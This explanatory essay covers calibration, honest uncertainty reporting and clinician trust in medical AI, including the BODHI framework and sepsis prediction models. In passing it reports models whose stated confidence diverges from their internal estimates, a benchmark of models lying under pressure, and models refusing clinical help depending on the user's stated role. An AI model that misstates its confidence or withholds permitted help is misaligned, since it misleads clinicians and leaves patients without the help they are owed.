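# Honest statement of confidence by medical AI, and how far clinicians should trust it

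## Calibration, trust and reliance: what the terms mean

Medical AI systems read scans, estimate a patient's risk of disease and answer clinicians' questions in ordinary prose. They can give wrong answers, and they can also appear more or less sure than they should. Clinicians can rarely check an answer on the spot, so its apparent confidence strongly influences how much weight they give it, and a confident error can do more harm than a hesitant one. Statisticians, computer scientists and human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) have each developed terms for this problem, some of which overlap confusingly.

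Suppose a family doctor sees a patient with a sore throat. *How do physicians decide to treat* (2014) uses the same complaint to show how doctors act under uncertainty. The doctor enters her findings in a clinical decision support program, software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient, and it shows "streptococcal infection, 90%". Antibiotics should help if that is right, but if the cause is a virus, the patient gets only the side effects. Before seeing the result, the doctor would have put the chance of a streptococcal infection at about 50%, and she has no rapid test available. She has to decide how much the 90% should change her estimate.

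### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose a medical practice checks 300 of a program's past diagnoses against what each patient actually had. The program gave 200 of them 90% confidence, and 140 of those (70%) were right. It gave the other 100 diagnoses 60% confidence, and 60 were right. The program's 60% figure is therefore accurate, but its 90% figure is 20 percentage points too high.

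Expected calibration error combines these gaps into one figure. The analyst groups the answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Here that gives (200/300 × 0.20) + (100/300 × 0), or about 0.13, where zero is perfect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the figure changes with the boundaries between groups, which researchers rarely justify. It also doesn't show whether a program is overconfident or underconfident. A program that understated its confidence by 20 points on the same 200 patients would also score 0.13, though it would have the opposite effect on prescribing.

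Medical statisticians use a finer scale. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, set out four levels. At the loosest, the average predicted risk matches the overall rate of disease. At the second, the predictions are also neither too extreme nor too moderate. At the third, which corresponds to the everyday definition above, 10 in 100 of the patients given a 10% risk have the disease. At the strictest, which Van Calster and colleagues regard as utopian, this holds for every possible combination of patient characteristics. The doctor's program doesn't reach even the loosest level, since its average stated confidence is 80% and it was right 67% of the time. The scale is useful for reading published claims, because *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* (2026), a review of AI in joint replacement, found several studies that had evidence for the loosest level but used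 language fit for a higher one.

Few practices could check calibration themselves. Van Calster and colleagues cite one suggestion that a precise calibration curve requires at least 200 patients with the disease and 200 without. Doctors who use a general-purpose language model can't easily look up its calibration either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for recent releases in nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

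Calibration is not enough to make a system useful. If one in ten patients with a sore throat at a practice has a streptococcal infection, a program that shows a 10% risk for every such patient is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the doctor choose whom to treat. It lacks discrimination, the ability to separate patients with a condition from those without it. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect system scores 1, and a system that does no better than chance, like this program, scores 0.5.

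The opposite combination, good ranking with inaccurate probabilities, tends to go unnoticed in medicine because researchers check discrimination far more often than calibration. Van Calster and colleagues describe two British models of ten-year heart risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, which had AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776 in a validation on 2 million patients. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. With treatment starting at a 20% risk, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham 206. A buyer who compared only discrimination would have chosen NICE Framingham, and nearly twice as many men would have been treated.

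Papers on language models often use the AUROC differently, to measure whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. By that measure, the 300 diagnoses score 0.55, barely above chance. If the manufacturer changed every displayed 90% to 70%, the calibration error would fall to zero, but the AUROC would stay at 0.55 because it depends only on the order of the confidences, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains. The displayed confidence would then match how often the program is right, but it would still be a poor guide to which diagnoses to doubt.

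### Calibration and honesty

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and honest if its stated confidence matches its own internal estimate. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) uses "honesty" differently, judging it by whether a model's confidence matches its actual ability, which is calibration as defined here. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that many supposed tests of honesty actually measure accuracy. Their own test, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes it, first elicits what a model treats as true and then checks whether the model contradicts this when a prompt pressures it to lie. On this test, larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

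Either property can fail without the other. If the program's internal estimate for the sore throat is 90% and the screen shows 90%, the display is honest, but it is miscalibrated if such patients have the infection only 70% of the time. If the manufacturer rescales the display so that an internal 90% appears as 70%, the program becomes calibrated, but its display no longer matches its internal estimate. Doctors would not object to that mismatch. A more harmful mismatch occurs when a system's internal signals separate patients well but the screen shows everyone the average risk. That display is also calibrated, but it leaves out the differences between patients that the doctor needs to know.

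Researchers have to use indirect measures to test whether a language model has an internal estimate of confidence that it could report honestly. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained a probe, a simple statistical model that takes another model's internal activity as input, on three small open models answering general-knowledge and mathematics questions. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, a single direction in that activity tracked how often the model got a question right (a correlation of 0.80). The model's stated confidence lay along a separate, almost perpendicular direction. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence. Sarfati and colleagues similarly report that, in models trained to forecast events, probes were much better calibrated than stated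 confidence. Neither team studied medical questions separately, and finding a signal with a probe does not prove that the model uses it.

Stated confidence is the confidence a system expresses to the user, often in a phrase such as "it is likely". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each such phrase corresponds to a steady level of internal confidence, which they estimated by asking the same question repeatedly and counting contradictions. For GPT-5, one of the 13 models tested, the confidence they had worked out for each phrase differed from the actual level by an average of 0.11 within one type of task and 0.26 on a different type, on a scale from 0 to 1. A clinician who has learned how much confidence a model's "probably" reflects on one type of question may therefore have learned little about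 what it reflects on another.

Calibration is more useful to doctors than honesty, because someone can check it against outcomes without examining the model's internals. Honesty matters more to whoever has to repair the system, because if the model already has a better internal estimate than the one it reports, the repair is to change how it reports that estimate.

### Noisy cases, unfamiliar patients and fixed limits

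A displayed confidence of 60% can have different causes. The case itself may be noisy or ambiguous, as with a blurred scan or symptoms that fit two diseases equally well. Machine-learning researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data does not remove it. The patient may also be unlike those the system learned from, which creates a form of epistemic uncertainty. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, give the example of a model that locates organs in MRI scans and is given a scan of a patient whose organs are mirrored left to right. Even if the scan is sharp, the model may be uncertain because its training data included few or no such patients. Fan (2025), in *Position Paper*, divides epistemic uncertainty further, into gaps in what a model has learned and patients who fall outside its training data altogether.

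A single probability may not show how uncertain the estimate is. Kompa and colleagues trained 1,000 versions of a simple heart-disease model, each on a slightly different resampling of the same patient records. Two patients had broadly similar average risks, 55% and 65%, but one patient's estimate varied twice as much across the versions as the other's (a standard deviation of 15.3 percentage points against 7.6). A doctor would have reason to want more information before acting on the more variable estimate.

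There is less agreement on what to do about each kind of uncertainty. For ambiguous questions, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstention, meaning that the system withholds an answer and tells the user so. Where the model lacks knowledge, they recommend more training or a search for further information. Kompa and colleagues want medical models to abstain on unfamiliar patients as well. Developers can retrain a model later, but a doctor seeing an unusual patient needs an immediate warning and a colleague's help. Conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one, is one way to produce such warnings.

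Some of a program's limits exist before it is used on any patient. If the developer tested it only on adults, it may still show 95% confidence for a six-year-old, and the clinician cannot tell from that number that it was never tested on children. The same is true at a hospital whose patients differ from those the developer used. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for obstructed coronary arteries, built on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its risk estimates were too high and too extreme. The Innsbruck doctors could not have seen this from any single patient's result. Limits of this kind belong in the system's documentation, and a well-calibrated display is no substitute for it.

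### Trust and reliance

The terms "trust" and "reliance" owe much to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that drew on research into autopilots, ships and process plants. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or person will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which in medicine means whether the clinician adopts, adapts or rejects the advice. Trust makes clinicians more inclined to rely on a program, but whether they do also depends on circumstances. A doctor may trust the program but not open it because her clinic is running late, or follow it despite distrusting it because she has nobody else to ask.

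Lee and See argued that trust in a machine should match what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to what human-factors researchers call misuse, and too little leads to disuse. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

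The tendencies behind these failures are called automation bias, which means giving a machine's advice more weight than it deserves, and automation neglect, which means giving it less. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes the first in users who defer to a system even with contrary evidence in front of them. In the sore-throat case, automation bias would move the doctor too far from her own even odds towards the program's 90%, and automation neglect would leave her too close to even odds. Clinicians show both tendencies. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that some clinicians accepted wrong recommendations, some dismissed alerts, and some lost trust in a system after a visible error although it was performing within its expected bounds.

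Trust can also match a program's accuracy on average and still be of little use, like a probability that never varies. A doctor who trusts the program moderately for every patient may be right about its overall accuracy, but she will follow it too readily for the patient with mirrored organs and too reluctantly for the textbook case. Lee and See therefore also ask that trust distinguish finely between levels of capability and change with the situation. Trust calibrated in this full sense rises and falls with how likely the program is to be right in each case. The doctor can adjust her trust this way only if she can observe something that also varies with the case, and the program's stated confidence is the obvious candidate.

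Questionnaires about trust are a weak guide to how much people rely on an AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a scale of trust and willingness to rely correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, which leaves more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Yet of the 57 studies that measured trust in the review by Strong and colleagues, 41 used self-report, 17 observed behaviour, and only 6 compared trust or reliance with whether the AI was right.

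Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes two measures of it that have spread since 2023. Both require people to commit to an answer, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. Suppose the doctor works through 100 old cases this way. In 70 of them, her first answer and the program's advice are both right or both wrong, and the measures exclude these cases. The other 30 might come out as follows.

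| Doctor's first answer | AI's advice | Doctor's final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 |

Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that she corrects after right advice: 12 of 20, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that she keeps after wrong advice: 7 of 10, or 70%. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% and 0%, and someone who always ignored it would score 0% and 100%, so reporting only one measure can mislead badly. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people better at accepting right advice than explanations that listed the features behind the advice. But people who saw examples were worse at keeping their own right answers than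 people who saw no explanation.

These measures ignore cases where the first answer and the advice are both wrong, although such a case may make a doctor more confident in her mistake. They also require a first answer given without help, but in a clinic the advice may already be on the screen. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers, so their results may not apply to clinicians.

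### The treatment threshold

How much an overstated 90% matters depends on what the doctor would do at 70%. Pauker and Kassirer formalised this in 1975, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate their reasoning. Let H be the net harm of treating a patient who does not have the disease, and M the net harm of leaving a patient who has it untreated. At a probability of disease p, withholding treatment costs p × M on average and giving it costs (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when

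p = H / (H + M)

and this is the treatment threshold. Above it, treating does less expected harm than not treating. If a missed disease is nine times as bad as needless treatment, the threshold is 10%; if needless treatment is nine times as bad, it is 90%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023) contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable because it can kill quickly, with chemotherapy for a suspicious lesion in the lung, where they want to be nearly certain. The 20% line for the heart-risk models implies, by the same arithmetic, that a missed case counts four times as much as an unnecessary treatment.

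Suppose the doctor regards a needless course of antibiotics as three times as bad as an untreated throat infection. She should then prescribe only if the probability of infection is above 75%. She would prescribe if she trusted the program's stated 90%, but she should not, because its true record is 70%. If she weighed the two harms equally, the threshold would be 50% and the overstatement would not change her decision. Miscalibration does harm when it moves a patient's estimated probability across the threshold, so the same expected calibration error can be harmful in one clinic but not in another.

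The formula assumes that no further test is available, and that the chance of disease and the harm it does are separate quantities. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the second assumption fails in much preventive treatment, such as blood thinners to prevent another clot, where the event to be prevented is itself the disease. In these cases, they compare the risk of the event with the treatment's harms divided by the fraction of events it prevents. They also account for the patient's values, since one person may fear a bleed more than a clot and another the reverse. A stated probability, however well calibrated, provides only p, so the doctor and the patient have to supply the harms on the other side of the comparison.

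## The proposal that medical AI must be able to say "I don't know"

When a clinician relies on an AI for the probability of disease, the treatment decision is only as sound as that number. Ethicists, doctors and machine-learning researchers have therefore argued that medical AI should be required to report how uncertain its output is for the individual patient, and should abstain when the output is too uncertain to help. They often phrase this as a demand that medical AI be able to say "I don't know". The argument depends on how clinicians use an AI's output, so it applies as much to a simple risk calculator as to a language model.

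### From weighing evidence to stating uncertainty

An AI's risk estimate is one piece of evidence among several. The clinician also has the examination, other test results and the patient's account, and must decide how much weight to give each. Sometimes they conflict. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) describe it as particularly thorny when the AI recommends one course of action and the physician has another in mind.

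In *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know*, Grote (2021) treats the ethical worries about medical AI as a question about knowledge: how can a physician tell whether to believe the system? Grote was replying to Durán and Jongsma, who had argued that doctors can be justified in trusting an algorithm they cannot inspect if the process behind it is reliable. Grote agrees that doctors can judge an opaque system by indirect evidence, but notes that novices who cannot evaluate a system tend to over-rely on it and follow its mistakes. Grote leaves aside Durán and Jongsma's other warning, that doctors should not defer blindly to AI because treatment involves value judgments.

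The sore-throat patient shows why weighing the program's answer requires information about the particular case. The doctor put the chance of a streptococcal infection at 50%, and she would prescribe antibiotics if it were above 75%. Suppose the program now shows the diagnosis "streptococcal infection" with no number. If it gives that diagnosis to 90% of similar patients who have the infection and 10% of those who don't, her estimate should rise to 90%, and she should prescribe. If the patient is unlike those the program learned from, and the figures are 60% and 40%, her estimate should rise only to 60%, and she should not prescribe. The screen looks the same in both cases, and the program's overall accuracy wouldn't help her because it averages over both kinds of patient.

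The usual safeguard against a bad recommendation is a clinician's review. If a system presents its wrong answers exactly as it presents its right ones, the clinician can either recheck all of them, which leaves little reason to use the system, or accept them all. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, described language models that gave fluent recommendations about patients whose context they had never been trained on, with the same confidence score as for a textbook case. A doctor may still notice that a diagnosis doesn't fit, but she can't use the score to decide which recommendations to check.

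Kompa and colleagues concluded that the ability to say "I don't know" is necessary for safe clinical use. Four of the most widely cited medical machine-learning models published since 2016, they noted, had no way to abstain. They see abstention mainly as a message to the clinician, so the system may still display its answer beside the warning. One way to build it is to give each outcome a cost: 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one, and α, somewhere between 0 and 1, for abstaining. If the system's best answer has a probability c of being right, answering costs 1 − c on average, so the system should abstain when

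1 − c > α

With α at 0.2, it answers only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. The rule works only if c is accurate. The program whose diagnoses at 90% confidence were right 70% of the time would have answered for all 200 of those patients, when it should have abstained for all of them.

A probability, even with an option to abstain, leaves out some of what a clinician needs to know. In *Computer Says*, an August 2026 editorial in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma ask that outputs also show which data a system depends on and what information it lacks. They propose a "scope boundary", a notice that a recommendation also requires the patient's experience and testimony. For example, a system might accurately predict how often a cancer drug causes numb fingers but have no record that the patient plays the violin. They group these demands under epistemic humility,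 the disposition to acknowledge and communicate the limits of one's knowledge. They write that in high-stakes medicine it is "arguably a normative requirement" and more than an attractive design feature.

### Why it is a matter of safety

Stated uncertainty counts as a safety property, not just a courtesy to the doctor, because it limits the harm when the system is wrong.

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 15% risk of a disease, and a missed case causes nine units of harm while a needless treatment causes one. Treatment is then worthwhile when the risk is above 10%. If a system shows a 5% risk for every patient, the doctors treat nobody, and the 150 patients who have the disease go untreated, which causes 150 × 9 = 1,350 units of harm. If the system shows the true 15%, the doctors treat everybody, and the 850 needless treatments cause 850 units of harm.

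The faulty system might simply divide every risk by three. It would then rank patients in the same order as the honest system, and so have the same AUROC, although it causes 500 more units of harm.

An understated risk can also keep doctors from seeing that a further test is worthwhile. Suppose a test detects 90% of cases, wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients and causes each patient 0.4 units of harm through discomfort and risk. Doctors who believed the risk was 5% would expect 540 units of harm from testing everyone and treating those who test positive, against 450 from doing nothing, so they would do nothing. Doctors who knew the risk was 15% would expect 620 units from testing, against 850 from treating everyone, so they would test. The harm would then be less than half the original 1,350 units.

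An "I don't know" could have the same effect without supplying the right number, if the doctors then disregarded the 5% and ordered the test. It would not help if they had no test, no colleague to ask and no better estimate of their own. The arithmetic also assumes that doctors act on what they see, and only experiments can show whether clinicians make fewer errors when an AI abstains.

### The BODHI framework

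Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the argument into a design in *Beyond overconfidence*. They call it BODHI (Bridging, Open, Discerning, Humble, Inquiring) and illustrate it with a largely fictional system named HECTOR, which reads the chest X-ray of a 78-year-old. HECTOR displays a 72% probability of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), plus or minus 11 points, and flags the patient's history as atypical. When the junior doctor clicks to disagree, it marks a worrying patch in the lower left lobe and reports that its training data came mostly from younger patients. The doctor therefore learns how uncertain the estimate is and why this patient may fall outside the system's competence.

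BODHI pairs humility with curiosity. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues use "curiosity" to mean that the system seeks information that would reduce its uncertainty. A map of clinical stakes and complexity shows when the system should exercise humility or curiosity.

| | Simple presentation | Atypical presentation |
|---|---|---|
| **Little potential harm** | Routine operation with few prompts | The system asks for more information |
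| **Life-threatening or irreversible harm** | The system defers to human oversight | The system asks for more information, and escalates or defers |

The map has no axis for how likely the system is to be right. A heart attack obvious from the heart trace would trigger human review even if the system almost never got such cases wrong, and the review might take time the patient doesn't have. A version in Critical Data's *BODHI Framework*, the project page of the consortium behind the design, plots complexity against the model's confidence instead. That is closer to the original argument, but the design then depends on the model's confidence already being calibrated.

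In this form BODHI is a conceptual proposal, which Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues based on theories of curiosity, studies of animals and the history of medical scandals, not on an experiment. The animal evidence, such as rats that seek more information before an uncertain decision, shows at most that this behaviour can be useful. Some of the scandals support the proposal better than others. Thalidomide's makers marketed it with more confidence than their safety data justified. But the Tuskegee researchers deliberately withheld effective treatment from men with syphilis, and better calibration would not have stopped them. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues acknowledge that racism and unequal power also played a part in these cases.

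In March 2026, *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Arslan, Benke and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of BODHI on two small language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The developers' software package, *BODHI*, prompts the model twice. The first prompt asks for a structured analysis of what the model concludes, what it is unsure about, what it needs to know, any warning signs, and what advice is safe to give. The second asks it to answer the user based on that analysis. The test used 200 cases from HealthBench Hard, the difficult portion of a set of health conversations that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians (Inspect Evals, *HealthBench*). Each model went through the cases five times.

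| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with an appropriate clarifying question, without BODHI | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| The same, with BODHI | 97.3% | 73.5% |
| Change in overall quality score | +16.6 points | +2.2 points |

The models changed their behaviour, and one model's quality score rose substantially, but the effect sizes are easy to misread. For GPT-4.1-mini's quality score, Arslan and colleagues report a Cohen's d (the difference divided by the spread of the scores) of 11.56, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Dividing the 16.6-point difference by 11.56 implies a spread of about 1.4 points, which is too small to be the variation between individual cases. It is probably the variation between repeated runs, so the d of 11.56 shows that the gain was repeatable but is a poor measure of its size.

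A larger gap in the evidence is that the main measures of curiosity and humility don't show whether the model hedged on the answers it got wrong, which a clinician needs to know to decide which answers to doubt. They count how often the model asks and hedges, and the prompts tell it to list its uncertainties and then express them. Both models are also well behind current ones. On HealthBench Hard, OpenAI reported scores of 0% for GPT-4o and 46.2% for GPT-5 in thinking mode, so newer models may gain less from the prompts or need different ones.

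Lange, who worked on BODHI, told Managed Healthcare Executive in July 2026 that it was still a research framework, tested only on written cases. MIT News' *How to create "humble" AI* reports that the team is building it into systems based on MIMIC, a large database of hospital records, and introducing it to clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health, a hospital network in Massachusetts. The design also includes an Epistemic Virtue Score, intended to check whether a system's confidence fits the uncertainty and complexity of the case. A trial comparing this score with actual errors would directly address the gap in the evidence.

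### Trust and humility in machines

Some philosophers think that nobody can properly trust an AI, however accurately it reports its limits. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, argues that people can rely on software but cannot trust it. A burglar who has noticed that a homeowner leaves at nine every Monday relies on her to do so again, but he doesn't trust her the way a patient in chronic pain trusts the doctor who has treated him for 15 years. On the accounts of trust that Hatherley discusses, the trusted party must have goodwill towards the other person or be able to take on an obligation, and software can do neither. If software misdiagnoses a patient who then dies, it makes no sense to blame the software, and people would look instead to its designers, the hospital or the supervising clinician.

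Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, offers three replies. One is that some accounts of trust do cover machines. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, for example, treats an artificial agent as trustworthy if people believe that it will do what it is supposed to do. Mainz's main reply is "so what?", because patients and doctors mostly want accurate and consistent output. He thinks a machine's lack of goodwill is no more a defect than a vintage sports car's inability to love its owner. Mainz also denies that trust creates obligations by itself. He imagines a patient who trusts his doctor not to tell his wife that a transfusion from their daughter would save his life. The doctor may have a legal duty of confidentiality, but Mainz finds it implausible that the patient's trust morally obliges the doctor to stay silent.

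Most of this dispute, as it bears on the proposal that AI should state its uncertainty, is about words. Lee and See use "trust" to mean an expectation that the system will help. This is close to what Hatherley calls reliance, and Hatherley accepts that software can be reliable. Replacing "calibrated trust" with "calibrated reliance" would not weaken the argument. Mainz's "so what?" doesn't defeat the proposal either, because an algorithm that is reliable overall is still wrong about some patients, and its overall record doesn't show which ones.

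A related complaint is that calling software humble credits it with a character it doesn't have. Starke and colleagues agree that AI systems cannot have virtues, because such systems lack consciousness and moral agency. They draw on the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea that an object can encourage virtue in its users, for example by prompting a doctor to justify a judgement or by pointing out missing data. They also read Rosalind Hursthouse's account of virtue as a way to judge actions instead of dispositions, and so call a system humble in a derivative sense if it consistently avoids claiming more than it can support. *Virtues for AI* goes further and treats all AI engineering as an attempt to make excellent, and therefore virtuous, agents.

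The proposal doesn't need either theory, because its requirements concern what appears on the screen, and anyone can check that against outcomes without deciding whether a machine can be humble. The complaint applies more strongly to the wording of the messages. One of HECTOR's messages to the junior doctor reads, "You might know something I don't", and a later one says that it would love to learn. A developer could print both sentences under every result, right or wrong. They might make the system more likeable, but any trust doctors gained from that would have no basis in its accuracy.

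### Constant hedging and disclaimers

A developer could also meet the demand for humility by having the system hedge about everything. The system would then understate its certainty, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore its hedging. Supporters of the proposal accept this. Starke and colleagues write that overly cautious output may be "equally misleading" when certainty is very high, and Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues contrast useful humility with "self-abasing hesitation". Under the earlier cost rule, with α at 0.2, a system that always abstains costs 0.2 per patient, while one that always answers and is right 95% of the time costs 0.05. Overstated doubt can also harm a patient by pushing their estimated probability of disease below the treatment threshold.

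Hedging can easily pass for safety in an evaluation. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) discusses a benchmark in which six leading models gave 3,600 responses to 60 clinical scenarios. The clinical facts stayed the same, but the models' willingness to help changed with the user's stated professional role. An automated evaluation may score the resulting refusals and referrals as appropriately cautious. But if a model has answered the same question for someone else, it probably didn't refuse because it lacked knowledge. A clinician who reads such a refusal as "I don't know" is misled about the model's limits.

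Since nobody can sensibly blame the software, a general disclaimer such as "always verify this result" may serve mainly to move responsibility from the developer to the clinician. It makes the doctor answerable for checking all 1,000 results without helping her choose which to check first. Lange told Managed Healthcare Executive that the burden should be on the system to make uncertainty visible, so that clinicians don't have to keep second-guessing a tool that sounds certain.

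A statement about the particular case commits the developer to something that can be checked. A hospital can compare a displayed 90% with what happened to the patients and show that it was wrong, which it can't do with "always verify". The objection still has some force, because a system that abstains on the hardest cases leaves them to the clinician, often during a busy shift, and a hospital that counted on the AI to save time may not have left enough for them. Legal liability for an error is a separate matter that depends on malpractice law.

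### When calibration holds only on average

A medical AI's confidence can be accurate across all patients but inaccurate for some groups of them. Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 patients an 8% risk of a disease, and 80 of them have it, so the system is perfectly calibrated overall. The disease is present in 45 of the 900 patients under 70 (5%) and in 35 of the 100 older patients (35%). If doctors treat only patients with a stated risk of at least 10%, they treat nobody. That threshold implies that missing a case does nine times as much harm as treating a patient without the disease. Leaving the older patients untreated therefore does 35 × 9 = 315 units of harm, while treating them all would have done 65, one for each older patient without the disease.

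The problem has no complete technical solution. Conformal prediction can guarantee that its set of possible diagnoses contains the right one for, say, 90% of patients on average, but Kompa and colleagues explain that it cannot in general give the same guarantee for each patient. They compare this to the difference between the average five-year survival for a cancer and one patient's chance of surviving. Even the average guarantee can fail when a system moves to a hospital with different patients.

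Developers can still check calibration separately in groups that are likely to differ, such as older patients, and warn clinicians about groups with too few patients to check. The 100 older patients here would be too few by the rule of thumb that Van Calster and colleagues cite. HECTOR's notice about its younger training patients is a warning of this kind. The doctor learns from it that the displayed risk may not apply, although she does not get a corrected one. The objection therefore justifies demanding more detailed reporting, but it is only a weak reason to withhold confidence altogether.

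### Whether greater accuracy would make the matter moot

If an AI became clearly better than doctors, perhaps they should simply follow it. Hatherley and Mainz agree on little else, but both quote the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, who hold that a practitioner who knows of a more accurate and reliable source should align her verdicts with it. On that view she has nothing left to weigh, which removes the premise of the argument for stating uncertainty.

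Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, deny that accuracy alone earns such deference. They argue that a doctor's authority comes from mastery of a scientific method that looks for causes and gives patients reasons, whereas machine learning finds correlations. They discuss a counterexample from the philosopher Alex John London, that doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without knowing why it works. They answer that medicine keeps trying to close such gaps in understanding. This is a reason to keep looking for causes, but a weaker reason for a doctor to overrule a system that is right more often than she is. A patient with an infection may reasonably care more about getting the right diagnosis than about how the system reached it.

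A better reply is that even a superior system makes errors, and it is useful to know which cases it is likely to get wrong. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 cases right. It marks 100 as uncertain and gets 60 of those right, along with 890 of the other 900. A doctor who follows it in every case makes 50 errors. If she would get 80 of the uncertain cases right on her own, she can follow the AI on the 900, use her own judgement on the 100, and make 30 errors. This works even if she is much less accurate than the AI overall, as long as she does better on the cases it marks.

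Doctors may well have something to add to a model's answers. Managed Healthcare Executive describes a randomised study in Pakistan in which 58 physicians worked through six written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, against 42.6% for those without. The model alone scored higher than either group, but physicians using it outscored it in about a third of cases. They would have lost those gains if they had always followed the model, and overruling it at random would have made the results worse.

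Kerasidou and Kerasidou mention a skin-cancer detection system, approved by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, that can already operate without a clinician weighing its output. Stating uncertainty matters at least as much for such systems, because a doctor may never see a difficult case unless the system abstains and refers it.

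## Two sepsis alarms, one of which can decline to answer

Hospitals have used sepsis alarms for years, and one of these systems can decline to answer. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition where the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and it accounts for about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Antibiotics and fluids work better the sooner they start. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, are common in other illnesses, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, which covers a rival alarm that US regulators cleared in 2026.

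A sepsis alarm reads the patient's electronic record at regular intervals, turns the latest vital signs and laboratory results into a risk score, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms, and staff who get too many may stop responding.

Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records to American hospitals, makes the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives patients a score even if its training data included no one like them. COMPOSER, which researchers at the University of California San Diego developed, withholds its score and labels the result "indeterminate" when a patient's data differ too much from its training data.

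### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported a University of Michigan team's test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.63, which meant the model did not rank patients well by risk. At a threshold of 6, it caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. The team also judged its calibration poor, so the score was not a reliable estimate of a patient's risk.

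Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, a definition that one of the Michigan researchers called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The definition affects calibration because a stated risk is always the risk of a defined outcome. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and found sepsis in 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of them, so no single set of probabilities could be calibrated to all three.

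Later tests supported the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled data from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and when an order raises the score, the increase mostly reflects what the doctor already suspects.

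### One score, four meanings
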